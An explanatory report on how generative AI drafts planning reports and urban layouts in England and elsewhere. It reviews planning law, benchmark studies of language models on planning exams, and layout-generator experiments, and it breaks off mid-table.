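# Human Expertise in Urban Planning When Generative AI Drafts Reports and Designs

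## What planners do and which parts generative AI can draft

Urban planning guides what people build, where they build it and what they use it for. Planners work for councils, developers or the consultancies that advise them. In the past few years they have gained access to generative AI, which is software that produces text or images on request. Its types include language models, which can write the first draft of a planning report, and layout generators, which can arrange streets, plots and houses on an empty site.

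Planners have two main jobs. The first is making a plan for an area, a document that earmarks land for homes, workplaces and open space and sets the policies for judging later proposals. The second is deciding applications, which are requests for permission to carry out a particular project, anything from a loft conversion to a new district. In England a council usually does both, and in that role it is called the planning authority. Central government guides both jobs through the *National Planning Policy Framework*, whose chapters cover topics from housing supply and town centres to flood risk and historic buildings. The latest version, which took effect for decisions on 17 August 2026, separates the policies for making plans from those for deciding applications. In *Creating a clear, rules-based planning system*, the housing minister, Pennycook (2026), presented this change as a clearer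 basis for decisions.

Layout generators matter mostly to the people who draw schemes, who are architects and planners working for applicants, and authorities preparing a masterplan for a large site. Language models can help with either job, but the report an authority's planner writes on each application has drawn the most attention.

### From submission to decision

Planning authorities first validate an application by checking that it includes the required forms, drawings and fee. Under the government's guidance, *Determining a planning application*, they then have eight weeks to decide most proposals, 13 weeks for major ones and 16 where the project needs an environmental impact assessment. Authorities often need longer. In the first quarter of 2026, they decided only 19% of major applications within 13 weeks, though they decided 91% within either that limit or a later date agreed with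 the applicant, according to the housing ministry's *Planning applications in England* (2026). At the end of March they had 114,600 applications in hand. This workload helps explain why a tool that drafts reports appeals to them.

A planning officer, a planner employed by the authority to assess applications, takes the case and usually visits the site, since drawings leave out details such as how overlooked the garden next door already is. Meanwhile the authority writes to neighbours, puts up a site notice, or does both, and asks specialist bodies for advice on matters such as roads or heritage. The law requires it to consult some of these bodies, called statutory consultees, on certain kinds of application. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, advises that an officer who goes against a statutory consultee's advice needs "cogent and compelling reasons".

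The officer then writes a report with a recommendation. Officers acting under delegated powers usually make the decision, though a committee of elected councillors sometimes does. In the first quarter of 2026, officers made 65,900 of authorities' 68,400 decisions, or 96%, compared with around 75% in 2000.

New national rules took this further on 31 October 2026. Officers must now decide some types of application, and others can reach a committee only if they meet national criteria. Residents can still comment, but councillors and parish councils can no longer call an application in to committee (Maidstone Borough Council, *Planning changes coming into force from 31 October*). County Durham has already put the changes into practice (Bailie, 2026, *Changes to planning and highway committees*). The Local Government Association wants ministers to review the rules a year earlier than planned,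 amid fears for local democracy (Eichler, 2026, *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns*). The share of applications decided by officers cannot rise much above 96%. But people are likely to care about the applications that councillors would once have called in, and more of those decisions may now depend on an officer's report alone.

If the authority refuses permission, its decision notice must give full reasons, and the applicant can appeal to a government inspector. If it grants permission, as it does in 87% of cases, the notice does not have to give reasons. The guidance therefore asks that the supporting paperwork, in practice mostly the officer report, show how the authority reached its decision.

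### Inside the officer report

No statute requires a decision notice to include an officer report, but most authorities write one because it is the easiest way to show that they considered what they had to. The Local Government Association's list of minimum contents begins with the reference number, the applicant's details, the proposal, and the address and description of the site. It then covers the site's planning history, its constraints and the relevant policies, followed by comments from the public and consultees. It ends with an analysis of the issues, a recommendation, and either conditions or reasons for refusal.

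These items differ in kind, as an imagined case shows. A family wants to build a two-storey extension at the back of its house, projecting four metres and standing two metres from the boundary. The neighbours object that it would darken their kitchen and lower the value of their home. The details of the proposal and the objections are facts that anyone can check against the drawings and letters.

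Next, the officer has to interpret policy. If the local plan forbids "unacceptable" loss of light, for example, the officer must decide whether a kitchen counts and whether a dim winter morning is unacceptable. The officer also has to sort the objections, because only material considerations, those relevant to planning, can count. East Cambridgeshire District Council's *Material planning considerations* lists common ones, including light, privacy, noise, trees and highway safety. The value of the house next door is a private interest and does not qualify. The report should mention a complaint about it and explain why it is not material.

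The last step is the planning balance, in which the officer weighs the proposal's benefits and harms against policy, such as the family's extra bedroom and the neighbours' loss of light. Under English law, the courts ultimately decide whether a consideration is material, but the decision-maker decides how much weight to give it, and the courts intervene only if the result is unreasonable. An officer can look up the length of the extension or the text of the policy, but not the right weight to give a neighbour's darker kitchen. The Local Government Association calls assigning weight the most critical part of the report.

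A language model can draft text for every one of these parts. It looks most useful for the site description, the planning history and the standard paragraphs on human rights and equality, which the Association already suggests building into templates. Some tasks that look clerical also need judgement. An officer who summarises 60 objections has to notice the one backed by evidence, since the substance of a point counts for more than the number of people who make it. The officer also has to interpret a consultee's failure to reply. The consultee may have run out of time, seen no need to comment or chosen to give no opinion, and the Association wants the report to make clear which. A draft with only the line "no response received" would be accurate but would omit the reason.

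People make drafting errors too. The Association warns of officers who type "does not" for "does", and says pasting text from an earlier report is among the most common sources of mistakes. Small slips can have serious consequences. For historic buildings, national policy distinguishes "substantial" from "less than substantial" harm, and the choice of phrase changes how the officer may weigh the harm against the benefits. A court can quash the permission if a report misleads the decision-maker seriously enough.

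### Rules and discretion

How much weighing there is to do depends on the country. In England's discretionary system, the authority must follow its development plan unless material considerations indicate otherwise, so it can refuse a proposal that fits the plan or approve one that doesn't. Authorities settle more in advance under zoning, which is the usual system in the United States and, in various forms, in much of the rest of the world. A zoning code divides the town into districts and sets rules for each, such as the permitted uses, the maximum height and the distance from the street. A builder who meets the requirements can generally expect a permit. Writing the code takes judgement, and so does deciding requests for exceptions or rezoning. A machine that checks an ordinary zoning application is largely comparing measurements with limits, which is much easier than drafting an English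 planning balance.

Real systems mix the two. Part of England's system is rule-based: under permitted development, national legislation grants permission in advance for certain works, some of which the authority never hears about. The August 2026 framework moves the rest of the system towards rules. Pennycook (2026), in *The new National Planning Policy Framework*, a letter to the body that hears appeals, described a "more rules-based approach". Within settlements, and for listed kinds of development outside them, the authority should approve a scheme unless adverse effects "substantially" outweigh its benefits. The framework also lists some benefits that deserve substantial weight, such as homes that meet an evidenced need.

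This probably doesn't leave planners with less to judge. *The revised NPPF* (Dehon, Townsend and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by barristers, identifies phrases in the new rules on which reasonable people will disagree. Some countryside schemes must be "physically well-related" to a settlement or station and of a scale that infrastructure can accommodate. A reasonable walking distance is around 800 metres, but the barristers ask whether that is measured along the pavement or in a straight line. Local policies that are "materially inconsistent" with national ones now get very limited weight, so someone must decide which inconsistencies are material. The barristers add that the decision-maker still determines weight, even where policy reads like an order. The new rules probably reduce the balancing exercise in plain cases, but in others they shift much of the argument from how much weight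 something deserves to what a phrase means.

### What planning writers mean by professional judgement

Professional judgement is the ability to decide well in a particular case when rules and data do not determine the answer. Planning scholars have written about it for half a century, and the current debate on AI borrows heavily from their work. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*

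Donald Schön, an American philosopher who studied professionals at work, argued that they practise "reflection-in-action" rather than simply applying science to problems. They try out a way of seeing the situation, meet resistance or surprise, and reframe it. For example, a planning officer might open a file about the height of an extension, then visit the garden and find that the problem is one side window, which the applicant could move.

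Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in 1973 that planning deals with "wicked problems", which have no definitive formulation. Every attempt to solve one is a one-shot operation, because planners can't undo the effects of building a road and start again. People judge the solutions as better or worse according to contested values, not as true or false.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, draws on Aristotle's distinction between *episteme* (universal scientific knowledge), *techne* (the skill of making or doing something) and *phronesis* (practical wisdom). In *What Aristotle tells us about AI and the planning profession*, Slade classes a planner's knowledge of demographics and ecology as episteme, knowing how to use mapping software as techne, and using both towards ethical ends in a specific situation as phronesis. According to Flyvbjerg, phronesis depends on context, needs experience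 that nobody can fully write down, involves ethical choice, and is exercised amid unequal power.

Slade, head of practice and research at the Royal Town Planning Institute, the British professional body, concludes that AI should support planners' judgement and cannot replace it. He also fears that authorities will redesign their procedures to suit the software at the expense of good outcomes. Deng and colleagues suggest that the limits of language models may be structural, because a model generates probable text and takes no part in the situation it describes. They add that a planning decision gets some of its legitimacy from the public deliberation behind it.

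The argument about legitimacy holds however capable the models become, because even a flawless draft is not a decision by someone residents can question. The claim that a system trained on text will write worse recommendations than an experienced officer is weaker, and only tests can settle it. Schön and Flyvbjerg give reasons to expect it, but their theories describe how people come to judge well, and a machine might reach similar recommendations in another way.

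On another view, much of this philosophy overlooks planners' routine work. Householder applications, to alter or extend a single home, made up 49% of planning decisions in England in the first quarter of 2026, and authorities granted 91% of them. The Local Government Association thinks a detailed report is a waste of time when such an application is uncontentious and needs no changes, since probably not even the applicant will read it. Some councils use a tick-box form instead, and where that is enough, there seems to be little reason not to have a machine fill it in.

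For a large share of cases this seems right, and Deng and colleagues themselves warn against needlessly refusing AI help with routine procedural work. But it is hard to know which cases those are. An officer uses the tick-box form after looking at the proposal and finding nothing awkward in it. The approval rate does not prove much either. A program that approved every householder application would have matched the authorities' decisions 91% of the time that quarter, but it would also have approved the roughly 3,000 schemes that they refused.

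### How the tools produce a draft

A language model is a very large set of numbers. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of text. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then fine-tune the model with smaller sets of examples and people's ratings so that it follows instructions and answers questions. To draft a report, the software feeds the case documents and an instruction into the model. The model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the draft is complete.

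That loop does not look anything up on its own. A model trained on thousands of officer reports will have learned that paragraphs on neighbours' light tend to cite a policy with a label like DM12, and it can write "DM12" for a council that has no such policy. This is a hallucination, meaning a statement, source or image detail that an AI system has made up and presents as fact. Out-of-date material causes a related error. A model whose training ended before August 2026 learned the old national framework, which protected "valued landscapes" and gave "great weight" to conserving historic buildings. The new framework drops "valued landscapes" and replaces "great weight" with "substantial weight".

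Developers reduce both problems by giving the model the current policies, or by letting it search for documents and check its citations before it answers. This helps a great deal with invented policy numbers, but less with misreadings of real policies, and hardly at all with facts that no document contains, such as what the officer would have seen from the neighbours' kitchen.

Layout generators start with a site boundary and a brief specifying the number of homes and amount of open space. Some follow written rules. They lay out streets, divide the blocks into plots, and score the result on measures such as floor area or daylight, then generate thousands of variations and keep the best. Factors left out of the scoring formula don't influence the design, so the highest-scoring layout may put a row of houses on top of a sewer. Other generators learn from examples. A diffusion model, for instance,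 learns to turn random noise into an image in small steps, guided by a written prompt or an outline of the site. The result looks like a plan because the model was trained on pictures of plans, but what looks like a road may lead nowhere and be too narrow for a fire engine.

In both cases, how polished the work looks is a poor guide to its accuracy. A planning officer's hurried report often has gaps and loose ends that warn a careful reader that it may contain errors, but the errors in an AI draft read as smoothly as the rest of it.

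AI drafting raises questions about judgement, accountability and skill. If the draft already contains a recommendation, which parts must the planner still work out independently, and will the planner do so after seeing a finished answer? Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Who carries that duty when software wrote the reasons, one officer approved them and no committee saw them? And if new planners build their judgement by working through simple extensions, how will they acquire it once a machine handles those cases? The last two questions have worried the profession since the early days of ChatGPT. In the American Planning Association's *Augmented* (2023), David Wasserman and Michael Flaxman listed "unaccountable process" and "skill atrophy" among the threats from generative AI.

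## Tests of language models on planning knowledge and reasoning

Researchers have mostly tested language models' knowledge of planning with exams, as professional bodies do with people. More recently, they have also asked models to read planning maps, grade plans and search city codes. Planning theorists predict that models will handle factual questions but fail at judgement, and these tests give some evidence on whether this prediction is right.

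### PlanGPT and the first exam

In 2024, He Zhu and colleagues in China introduced PlanGPT, a system built for planners. It combines a language model, a document search tuned to planning texts, and other software tools. According to Deng and colleagues, PlanGPT did better than general models at drafting statutory documents and analysing policy.

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2025) noted in *UrbanPlanBench* that projects of this kind often relied on case studies. They instead tested models on 300 multiple-choice questions from China's 2022 qualification exam for planners, with 100 each on principles, related professional knowledge, and management and regulations. Candidates need 60 correct answers in each subject, and about 10% pass each year. Of the 25 models tested, only Alibaba's Qwen2-70B passed, scoring 62, 71 and 64. The models did worst on management and regulations, averaging 34.5%.

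Those models are now old, but the study is still useful for showing how question format affects scores. In each subject, 80 questions had one right option out of four, and 20 had between two and four right options out of five. Random guessing would score 25% on the first kind and 4% on the second. Even Qwen2-70B dropped from 69% on the single-answer regulations questions to 45% on those where it had to find every right option.

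GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 37% on professional knowledge when it answered directly, and between 62% and 65% when it could first reason step by step or search textbooks and past papers. On regulations, the same help raised its score from 37% to around 50%. Training models on 30,000 extra planning questions and answers helped much less. This suggests that an authority choosing a tool should care more about which documents it can search than about whether its maker trained it on planning.

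### Urban Planning Bench

Deng and colleagues, with He Zhu as joint lead author, published a more ambitious test, Urban Planning Bench, in June 2026. They wanted to separate the planning knowledge that a model can copy from the knowledge that it can't. Their 405 scenarios fill a grid of four areas of knowledge by five levels of mental task. The areas are principles, neighbouring disciplines, governance (law and procedure) and practice. The levels run from Remember up to Evaluate and come from Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of mental tasks that teachers use.

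The team started from American exam-preparation materials, 2,150 Chinese exam questions and courses at four universities. For the American version, they replaced Chinese institutions with rough equivalents. For example, they replaced China's chain of planning permits with steps such as site plan approval and building permits. A language model helped draft the scenarios, and five experts reviewed them.

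Each of the 25 models answered a Chinese and an American set. Another language model scored the answers, and a five-member panel of academics and practitioners assessed answers at the top two levels. The team tested nine versions of the scoring instructions by comparing the automatic scorer's marks with the panel's on 60 scenarios. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two markers put answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The best version reached 0.67 and the worst 0.38. The team kept the best version, but 0.67 probably overstates its agreement with the panel somewhat because they chose it using the same 60 scenarios. Even at 0.67, the scorer and the panel will often disagree about a particular answer, so gaps of a few points between models mean little.

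The table shows average scores for all 25 models. The Chinese and American columns are averages of the scores that Deng and colleagues list for each model.

| Level | What the model has to do | Chinese set (%) | American set (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the one correct statement | 87.2 | 92.0 | 89.6 |
| Understand | Select every correct statement | 62.3 | 48.3 | 55.3 |
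| Apply | Work through a planning scenario | 73.8 | 78.6 | 76.2 |
| Analyze | Judge a claim true or false | 77.5 | 86.2 | 81.8 |
| Evaluate | Supply the right technical term | 32.0 | 43.8 | 37.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, did best overall, with 82.5% on the Chinese set and 86.4% on the American set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest American score, 91.1%, but scored 47.2% on the Chinese set. Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download, scored 80.0% and 83.2%. The weakest model overall, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored less than 40% on both.

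Deng and colleagues take the dip at Understand and the low scores at Evaluate as evidence that models that learn from patterns in text can't reliably connect pieces of planning knowledge. They argue that even knowledge that looks simple depends on local institutions and history. Their broader conclusion is that practical judgement remains, "for now and perhaps inherently", a human achievement.

### How much the question format explains

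Each level mostly had its own question format, so the scores reflect the difficulty of the format as well as the thinking. Guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right, but only about 4% of the Understand questions if they follow the Chinese exam. The usual correction for guessing rescales scores so that chance counts as zero and a perfect score as 100. It lowers the 82% at Analyze to about 64% and the 55% at Understand to about 53%, which shrinks the 26-point recovery between the two levels to about 10 points.

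Select-all questions are also hard for models outside planning. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 1,604 such questions from fields including law and biomedicine. The best model chose exactly the right set of options 41.8% of the time, and nearly all the models tended to pick too few. In a follow-up with three models, the average rose from 33% to 54% when the question included the number of correct options. Much of the dip at Understand would probably appear in an exam on any subject. Deng and colleagues report that the dip persists after they control for difficulty as rated by experts, but that control doesn't remove the effect of a question format that lowers scores.

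The Evaluate level matters most to the claim about judgement, but it is the weakest part of the design. One item describes a city whose structure changes from rings into several loosely connected centres, and the correct answer is the name of the theory, "multiple nuclei model". Deng and colleagues say this level tests practical wisdom most directly, but the item looks much more like a vocabulary test, and an officer with 20 years' experience could easily miss it. Scores at this level, including Gemini 2.5 Flash's 82.7% on the American items, are therefore not evidence of how well models weigh benefits and harms.

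The scores by area of knowledge don't support the conclusion either. If models lacked practical judgement in particular, they should do much worse on practice than on theory, but they averaged 65.6% on practice, 67.6% on principles, 68.8% on governance and 69.3% on neighbouring disciplines. A chart in the paper shows that the team's original figures ranged from 48.2% to 72.4%, with practice far behind, and that checking the data removed most of the gap. The argument about practice seems to have been based on the original figures and not revised after the check.

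Some results seem to come from faults in the test. On the Chinese recall questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 40.7%, while Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, scored 90.1%. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because Google's training data is mostly English. But Gemini scored 84.0% on the Chinese true-or-false items, which would be surprising if it couldn't follow Chinese planning. The single-choice format alone can't explain the low score either, because Gemini scored 97.5% on the same kind of question in the American set. A likelier cause is the way the test handled Gemini's Chinese replies. Correct answers would count as wrong if Gemini formatted them in a way the scoring software didn't expect, or reached its length limit before giving them.

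Scoring faults do happen. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a standard program failed to extract models' answers from multiple-choice tests. On easy science questions, the failure rate was close to zero for most models but 98.7% for one. Urban Planning Bench used a language model to mark answers, which should cope better with odd layouts, and the sample replies in its appendix are all in English. A scoring fault is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but it is unconfirmed.

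The suspicion also affects another finding. American-made models scored an average of 13.6 points higher on the American set than on the Chinese one, while Chinese-made models did about equally well on both. Deng and colleagues infer that models do best on the planning system that their training data covers most. But three of the eight American models, including Gemini, account for most of the gap, and the other five average a gap of about 3 points. The inference may still be right, because in Zheng and colleagues' exam the mainly English models scored 26.8% on Chinese regulations and the Chinese models scored 45.9%, with much smaller gaps in the other two subjects.

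The results of the two exams are also hard to reconcile. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered between 35% and 40% of Zheng and colleagues' single-answer questions, but 95.1% of the Chinese recall items in Urban Planning Bench. Part of the gap comes from step-by-step reasoning, which only Urban Planning Bench, the later test, used throughout. Its questions, which a language model helped write, may also be easier.

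Of the 25 models tested, 22 were open models that anyone can download, but not the largest of these, and three were small commercial models. None was a frontier model of December 2026. Deng and colleagues chose the models partly because councils with strict data rules may run such models themselves, and they warn against treating the scores as the best that language models can do.

### Four ways to fail

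Deng and colleagues also read the models' answers and sorted the failures into four types. The most common was regulatory hallucination, in which a model combines pieces of real rules from different places or periods into a requirement that doesn't exist.

In the paper's worked example, models had to say whether, under "the general laws of urban development", towns often grow without clear planning guidance. The expected answer was false because Chinese policy steers the growth of towns, though the question does not mention China. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered "true", which was wrong but did not invent a rule. The paper puts this item at the Analyze level in one place and at Apply in another.

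The second type, conceptual conflation, means confusing ideas that planners keep separate. In an example that does fit this label, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o-mini both accepted the statement that medieval European towns developed through functional zoning, a modern idea.

Deng and colleagues name the third type "wickedness paralysis", after Rittel and Webber's wicked problems. The model lists every consideration without choosing between them. In one scenario, an owner wants an exception to the zoning rules, and the character of the neighbourhood conflicts with the need for affordable homes. Models typically covered character, housing supply, fairness, property rights and precedent, then concluded that the decision should balance all interests, which would not count as a recommendation from a planning officer. Deng and colleagues attribute this to training that favours balanced, uncontroversial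 answers. If they are right, a model developer could train it away, and a firm instruction to recommend approval or refusal might be enough. The test didn't measure whether the resulting recommendations would be any good.

The last type is the "phronetic deficit", a lack of practical wisdom. Models that assessed an update to a city's comprehensive plan mentioned the right considerations and literature, but the panel found them short on "professional sense", such as a feel for what is politically feasible and where plans stall. This may be the most important of the four types, but it has the least evidence. No planners answered the same questions, so it is unknown whether the panel would have found a planner's written answer wiser. The appendix gives no separate example and counts another model's answer of "true" to the town question as a sign of the deficit.

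### Questions closer to judgement

In June 2026, the same research group published a second benchmark, *PlanBench-V*, whose results suggest the opposite (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *PlanBench-V* tested 17 models on planning maps, mostly from China and the United States. Most of its 1,629 questions ask what a map shows or which policies apply to it. But 29 are closer to a planner's real work, such as those that ask for a scheme's strengths and weaknesses, or which direction of growth suits a site and why. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 against reference answers that planners had corrected.

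The best model from the 2025 round, GPT-4o, scored 1.342, and the best from 2026, Qwen3.6-Plus, scored 1.701. Average scores rose most for evaluating schemes, from 0.803 to 1.427 (78%), and those for decision-making rose from 0.969 to 1.470. The 2026 models did about as well on these two tasks as on recognising map features, where they averaged 1.402. Three graduate planning students answered 40 of the benchmark's questions and scored between 1.255 and 1.377, depending on which of four models marked their answers.

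Chen and colleagues conclude that evaluative tasks remain a central challenge and that current models are fundamentally ill-suited to professional planning. The models' answers do have problems, such as long, unfocused replies and weak grounding in policy, but the scores give little support to the idea that the models are worse at judgement than at other tasks.

These results don't prove that models judge well either. They rest on only twenty-nine questions, all from the Chinese exam. The students were not experienced officers, and they answered a different sample of questions from the models. An older Qwen model wrote the first drafts of the reference answers, which may have helped its successor place first. The automatic markers also disagreed most on a few kinds of question, including decision-making. The results reasonably support only the inference that much of what held models back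 on such questions in 2025 was temporary, which counts against Deng and colleagues' suggestion that the limits are structural. The 2026 round included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but again no frontier model of December 2026.

### Grading plans and reading codes

Other researchers have tested models on work that planners and planning academics do, such as plan evaluation. In plan evaluation, trained readers use a checklist to record whether a plan contains elements such as measurable goals or a timetable. The process is slow, and readers disagree with one another. Fu, Wang and Li (2024) had ChatGPT evaluate 10 climate change plans and found that it matched the human coders 68% of the time on average.

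In *Automating Plan Evaluation Using Agentic Large Language Models* (2025), Fu and Li improved on this by adding document search and having several copies of a model work together. They found the results generally comparable with human coding. Together, the copies made less than half as many of the common errors as a single model. Most of the remaining mistakes came from limited knowledge of planning and from "overimplication", which seems to mean crediting a plan with more than its text supports. An officer should watch for the same fault in summaries of an applicant's documents, where "the developer will consider a cycle path" can easily become a promise to build one.

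Salazar-Miranda (2026), in *What Do City Codes Say About Climate Risk?*, used GPT-4o-mini to search 3.6 million sentences from the codes of 204 American cities for rules on natural hazards. A human coder independently checked 299 sentences. The coder agreed with 88% of the sentences the model marked as relevant, and the model found 86% of those the coder considered relevant. That is accurate enough to establish that flooding takes up 61% of the text on hazards but makes up only 9% of the average city's risk. A single planning application would require greater accuracy, because a tool that misses one relevant sentence in seven may miss the one that sets the floor level of a house on a flood plain. A newer model would probably miss fewer, but an authority would need to measure that on its own policies.

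Scores also tend to fall when a model has to write out its answer. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) tests 12 models in a neighbouring field, Hong Kong's fire safety code. Commercial models got about 80% to 90% of the multiple-choice questions right. When experts rated the models' written answers, accuracy was around 50% to 70%, and most answers had major problems. None of the automated measures tracked accuracy. Drafting an officer report is much more like interpreting a code in writing than choosing from a list of options, so a tool's exam score probably overstates how well it will draft.

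### Delegation by type of task

Based on their results, Deng and colleagues advise planning offices to use what they call differential delegation, which sorts tasks into three groups. Planners can delegate literature reviews, first scans of environmental issues and scenario generation to a model, subject to ordinary professional review. For tasks that apply knowledge to a particular project, a model can write a first draft, which a planner then revises heavily and checks against authoritative sources using a set procedure. Planners should not delegate interpreting regulations, choosing between conflicting values, or developing strategies for carrying out a plan.

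The boundaries are based on the scores, but the scores don't support them at either the permissive or the strict end. At the permissive end, nobody asked these models to write a literature review, and success at picking correct statements and spotting false ones doesn't show that they can. At the strict end, "regulatory interpretation" includes both finding the rule that applies, where document search helps a lot, and deciding what a disputed phrase in that rule means, which the benchmark barely tests.

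Two parts of the proposal still hold because they don't depend on the scores. The first is that an office should hand a task to a model only if reviewing the output takes less effort than doing the task from scratch. The office can measure this itself, and the answer will change as models improve. The second is that it should check work more strictly when an error could do more harm, especially to people's rights. A wrong statement of the flood policy deserves more attention than a wrong date in a site history, even if the two errors are equally likely.

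The ban on delegating choices between values is also justified, because someone has to be accountable for the choice. Deng and colleagues further argue that models can't make such choices, but their data don't establish this.

### From exam questions to real cases

Much of a planning officer's skill lies in noticing what is missing from the file, and an exam question that supplies all the relevant facts can't test for that. Suppose a family wants to extend its house towards the neighbours' kitchen. An exam question would state the distance to the boundary, identify the window and quote the policy on light, and a good model would probably handle it well. In the real case, nobody has told the officer that the window matters, and the neighbours may have written mainly about the value of their house.

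Exam questions also need answers that markers agree on, so exams tend to leave out cases where competent planners would differ, which are the cases where judgement matters most. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would give experienced officers and a model the same complete files, including the muddled ones, and have other officers compare the recommendations without knowing who wrote which.

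Passing an exam also means less for a model than for a person. A candidate who knows the regulations has usually picked up other abilities, such as reading a drawing or recognising an implausible claim, and the exam works partly because these go together. A model may answer questions about the regulations correctly without having those abilities. The questions may also have been in its training data, since past papers circulate widely. And an average score doesn't show which answers were wrong. If a model gets 95% of questions right, its errors could be random or could all concern listed buildings, and a planning authority would need to know which before relying on its drafts.

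## Experiments with AI-generated layouts and urban designs

A site has many possible layouts and no correct one to check them against, so researchers who test layout generators must first decide what makes one layout better than another. They have chosen very different measures, which explains much of the disagreement about whether these tools help.

### From a site boundary to a layout

*Generative AI for Urban Design* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that learns from maps of real cities and follows the stages urban designers already use. It generates roads and land use first, then buildings, then a detailed picture.

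The software first turns a square of land 450 metres across into an image that shows only the features the design must leave in place, which are water, railways and major roads. The brief is a text prompt with figures, such as a request for a map of New York with 79.2% of the land residential, 15.4% commercial and 3.6% park, and with roads covering 18% of the area.

A diffusion model then generates the map. Because the text doesn't specify where the river runs, He and colleagues used ControlNet, which gives a ready-made image model an extra, trainable copy of part of its network. This copy learns to follow the constraint image, which keeps the river and railway in place while the text guides the mix of uses. The first stage produces a coloured map of minor roads and plots, with each plot marked as residential, commercial, manufacturing, park or mixed use.

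The second stage takes this map and a new prompt, such as 20.5% low buildings, 40.6% medium, 5.6% high and 33.3% open space. It draws the outline of each building in one of three shades of grey, with darker shades for taller buildings. The third stage turns the drawing into what looks like a satellite photograph, with roofs, trees and paths, partly to help the public picture the scheme.

Designers can intervene twice in each stage. They write the prompt, then choose one of the model's drafts and correct it before feeding it into the next stage. For example, they can connect a street that leads nowhere before the model adds houses along it. But the prompts in this study mostly contain proportions. A designer can request 3.6% park without specifying where the park should go or who will use it.

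### Results of the stepwise study

The team trained the system on about 45,500 images from New York and Chicago and tested it on 611 images from sites that were not in the training data. They compared it with Pix2Pix, an older model that translates one image into another, and with a version of Pix2Pix they extended to accept the same target numbers.

They first measured how realistic the images looked using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network and measures how far apart the two sets are. Lower scores are better. On New York's road and land-use maps, the new system scored 81, while both versions of Pix2Pix scored above 185.

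Next they checked whether the layouts followed the brief, using R², which is 1 when the layouts match the requested numbers exactly. For land use, the new system scored 0.84 in New York and 0.78 in Chicago, compared with 0.33 and 0.68 for the extended Pix2Pix. The average error was about four percentage points. But the extended Pix2Pix did just as well on open space in New York.

He and colleagues also built a version of their own system that went from site to buildings in a single step:

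| Measure | Three-stage system | Single step |
|---|---|---|
| Realism (FID, lower is better) | 49.8 | 74.7 |
| Road density (R²) | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Building height (R²) | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Open space (R²) | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Splitting the task improved the results on every measure. But no designers took part in these tests, so the gain came from giving the model one problem at a time. The tests don't show how much a designer's corrections would add, or whether designers would make them instead of accepting a plausible draft, a tendency known as automation bias.

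The drafts needed correcting. To show variety, the team generated ten layouts from one prompt that asked for 79.8% housing and 19.7% park. One had a large square park, another had a park along the main road, and others had small parks scattered among the houses. All ten met the prompt's requirements, but at least two had dead-end roads, because the prompt specified how much road to include but not where the roads should lead.

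He and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, which produced little more than blocks of colour, but that is weak evidence about the far more capable general models of late 2026. The team considers its own system better suited to open land than to renewing existing districts, where landowners and legal constraints strongly shape the result.

### Software against planners in 2023

An earlier line of research used reinforcement learning rather than imitating existing cities. In reinforcement learning, software tries something, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to two Beijing communities of about four square kilometres each. The software kept the existing roads and homes and placed schools, clinics, offices, shops and parks one at a time. It then received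 one score for service, based on how many kinds of facility residents could reach within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle, and another for ecology, based on how well parks and open space covered the area. It trained on more than a million attempts.

Eight experienced planners from Britain and China worked on the same sites as the software, to the same requirements. In the Dahongmen community, the software scored 0.75 for service and 0.90 for ecology, while the planners' best scores were 0.66 and 0.78. In Huilongguan, it scored 0.71 for service, which one planner equalled, and 0.73 for ecology, compared with the planners' best of 0.62.

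However, the software had been trained on the formula used to score all the plans, while the planners relied on experience. The result shows that the software was better at maximising two numbers, which is useful but much narrower than planning. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the "hundreds of rules" that apply in practice, and that real plans must also deal with land ownership and segregation. In a further test, they added a rule to keep schools away from hospitals by blocking the forbidden plots, and the scores did not fall. Adding a single rule is an easy test, because real rules can conflict with one another.

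The team also had 100 designers with postgraduate-level training compare ten pairs of plans blind. Each pair had one plan by a person and one by the software, both following a concept that people had set. Votes split fairly evenly in most pairs, but the software's plan won 76 votes in one pair and 85 in another. So designers looking at coloured maps found no general weakness in the software's layouts, though many weaknesses don't show on a map. The people who drew the plans took 50 to 100 minutes over the two sites, while the software took less than a second after about two days of training.

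Paolo Santi of MIT said at the time that the work left "many avenues open", according to Tsinghua University, where the team is based. He later wrote *Urban planning in the era of large language models* with Zheng, Xu and colleagues, including some of the team's members. The paper argues that language models could help planners develop concepts, generate designs and evaluate the results.

Newer systems combine the two techniques. In *Intelli-Planner* (2026), a language model recommends a use for each plot while the reinforcement-learning software trains. The system was tested on areas in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. *CityPlanner* (2026) trains a small language model to do the planning itself, on tasks such as allocating land, building roads and placing stations. Its benchmark has 5,670 of these tasks from Chinese cities but compares the system only with other software. Contests with working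 planners, like the one in 2023, still seem rare.

### Choosing the weights

The 2023 software calculated a layout's total score by multiplying its service score by a weight and adding its ecology score. Changing this seemingly technical weight can change which layout scores highest.

A hypothetical site has two candidate layouts. Layout A provides all the homes in the brief but little open space, so it scores 1.0 on homes and 0.4 on open space. Layout B has fewer homes and more open space, so it scores 0.6 on homes and 0.9 on open space.

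| Weights | Layout A | Layout B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
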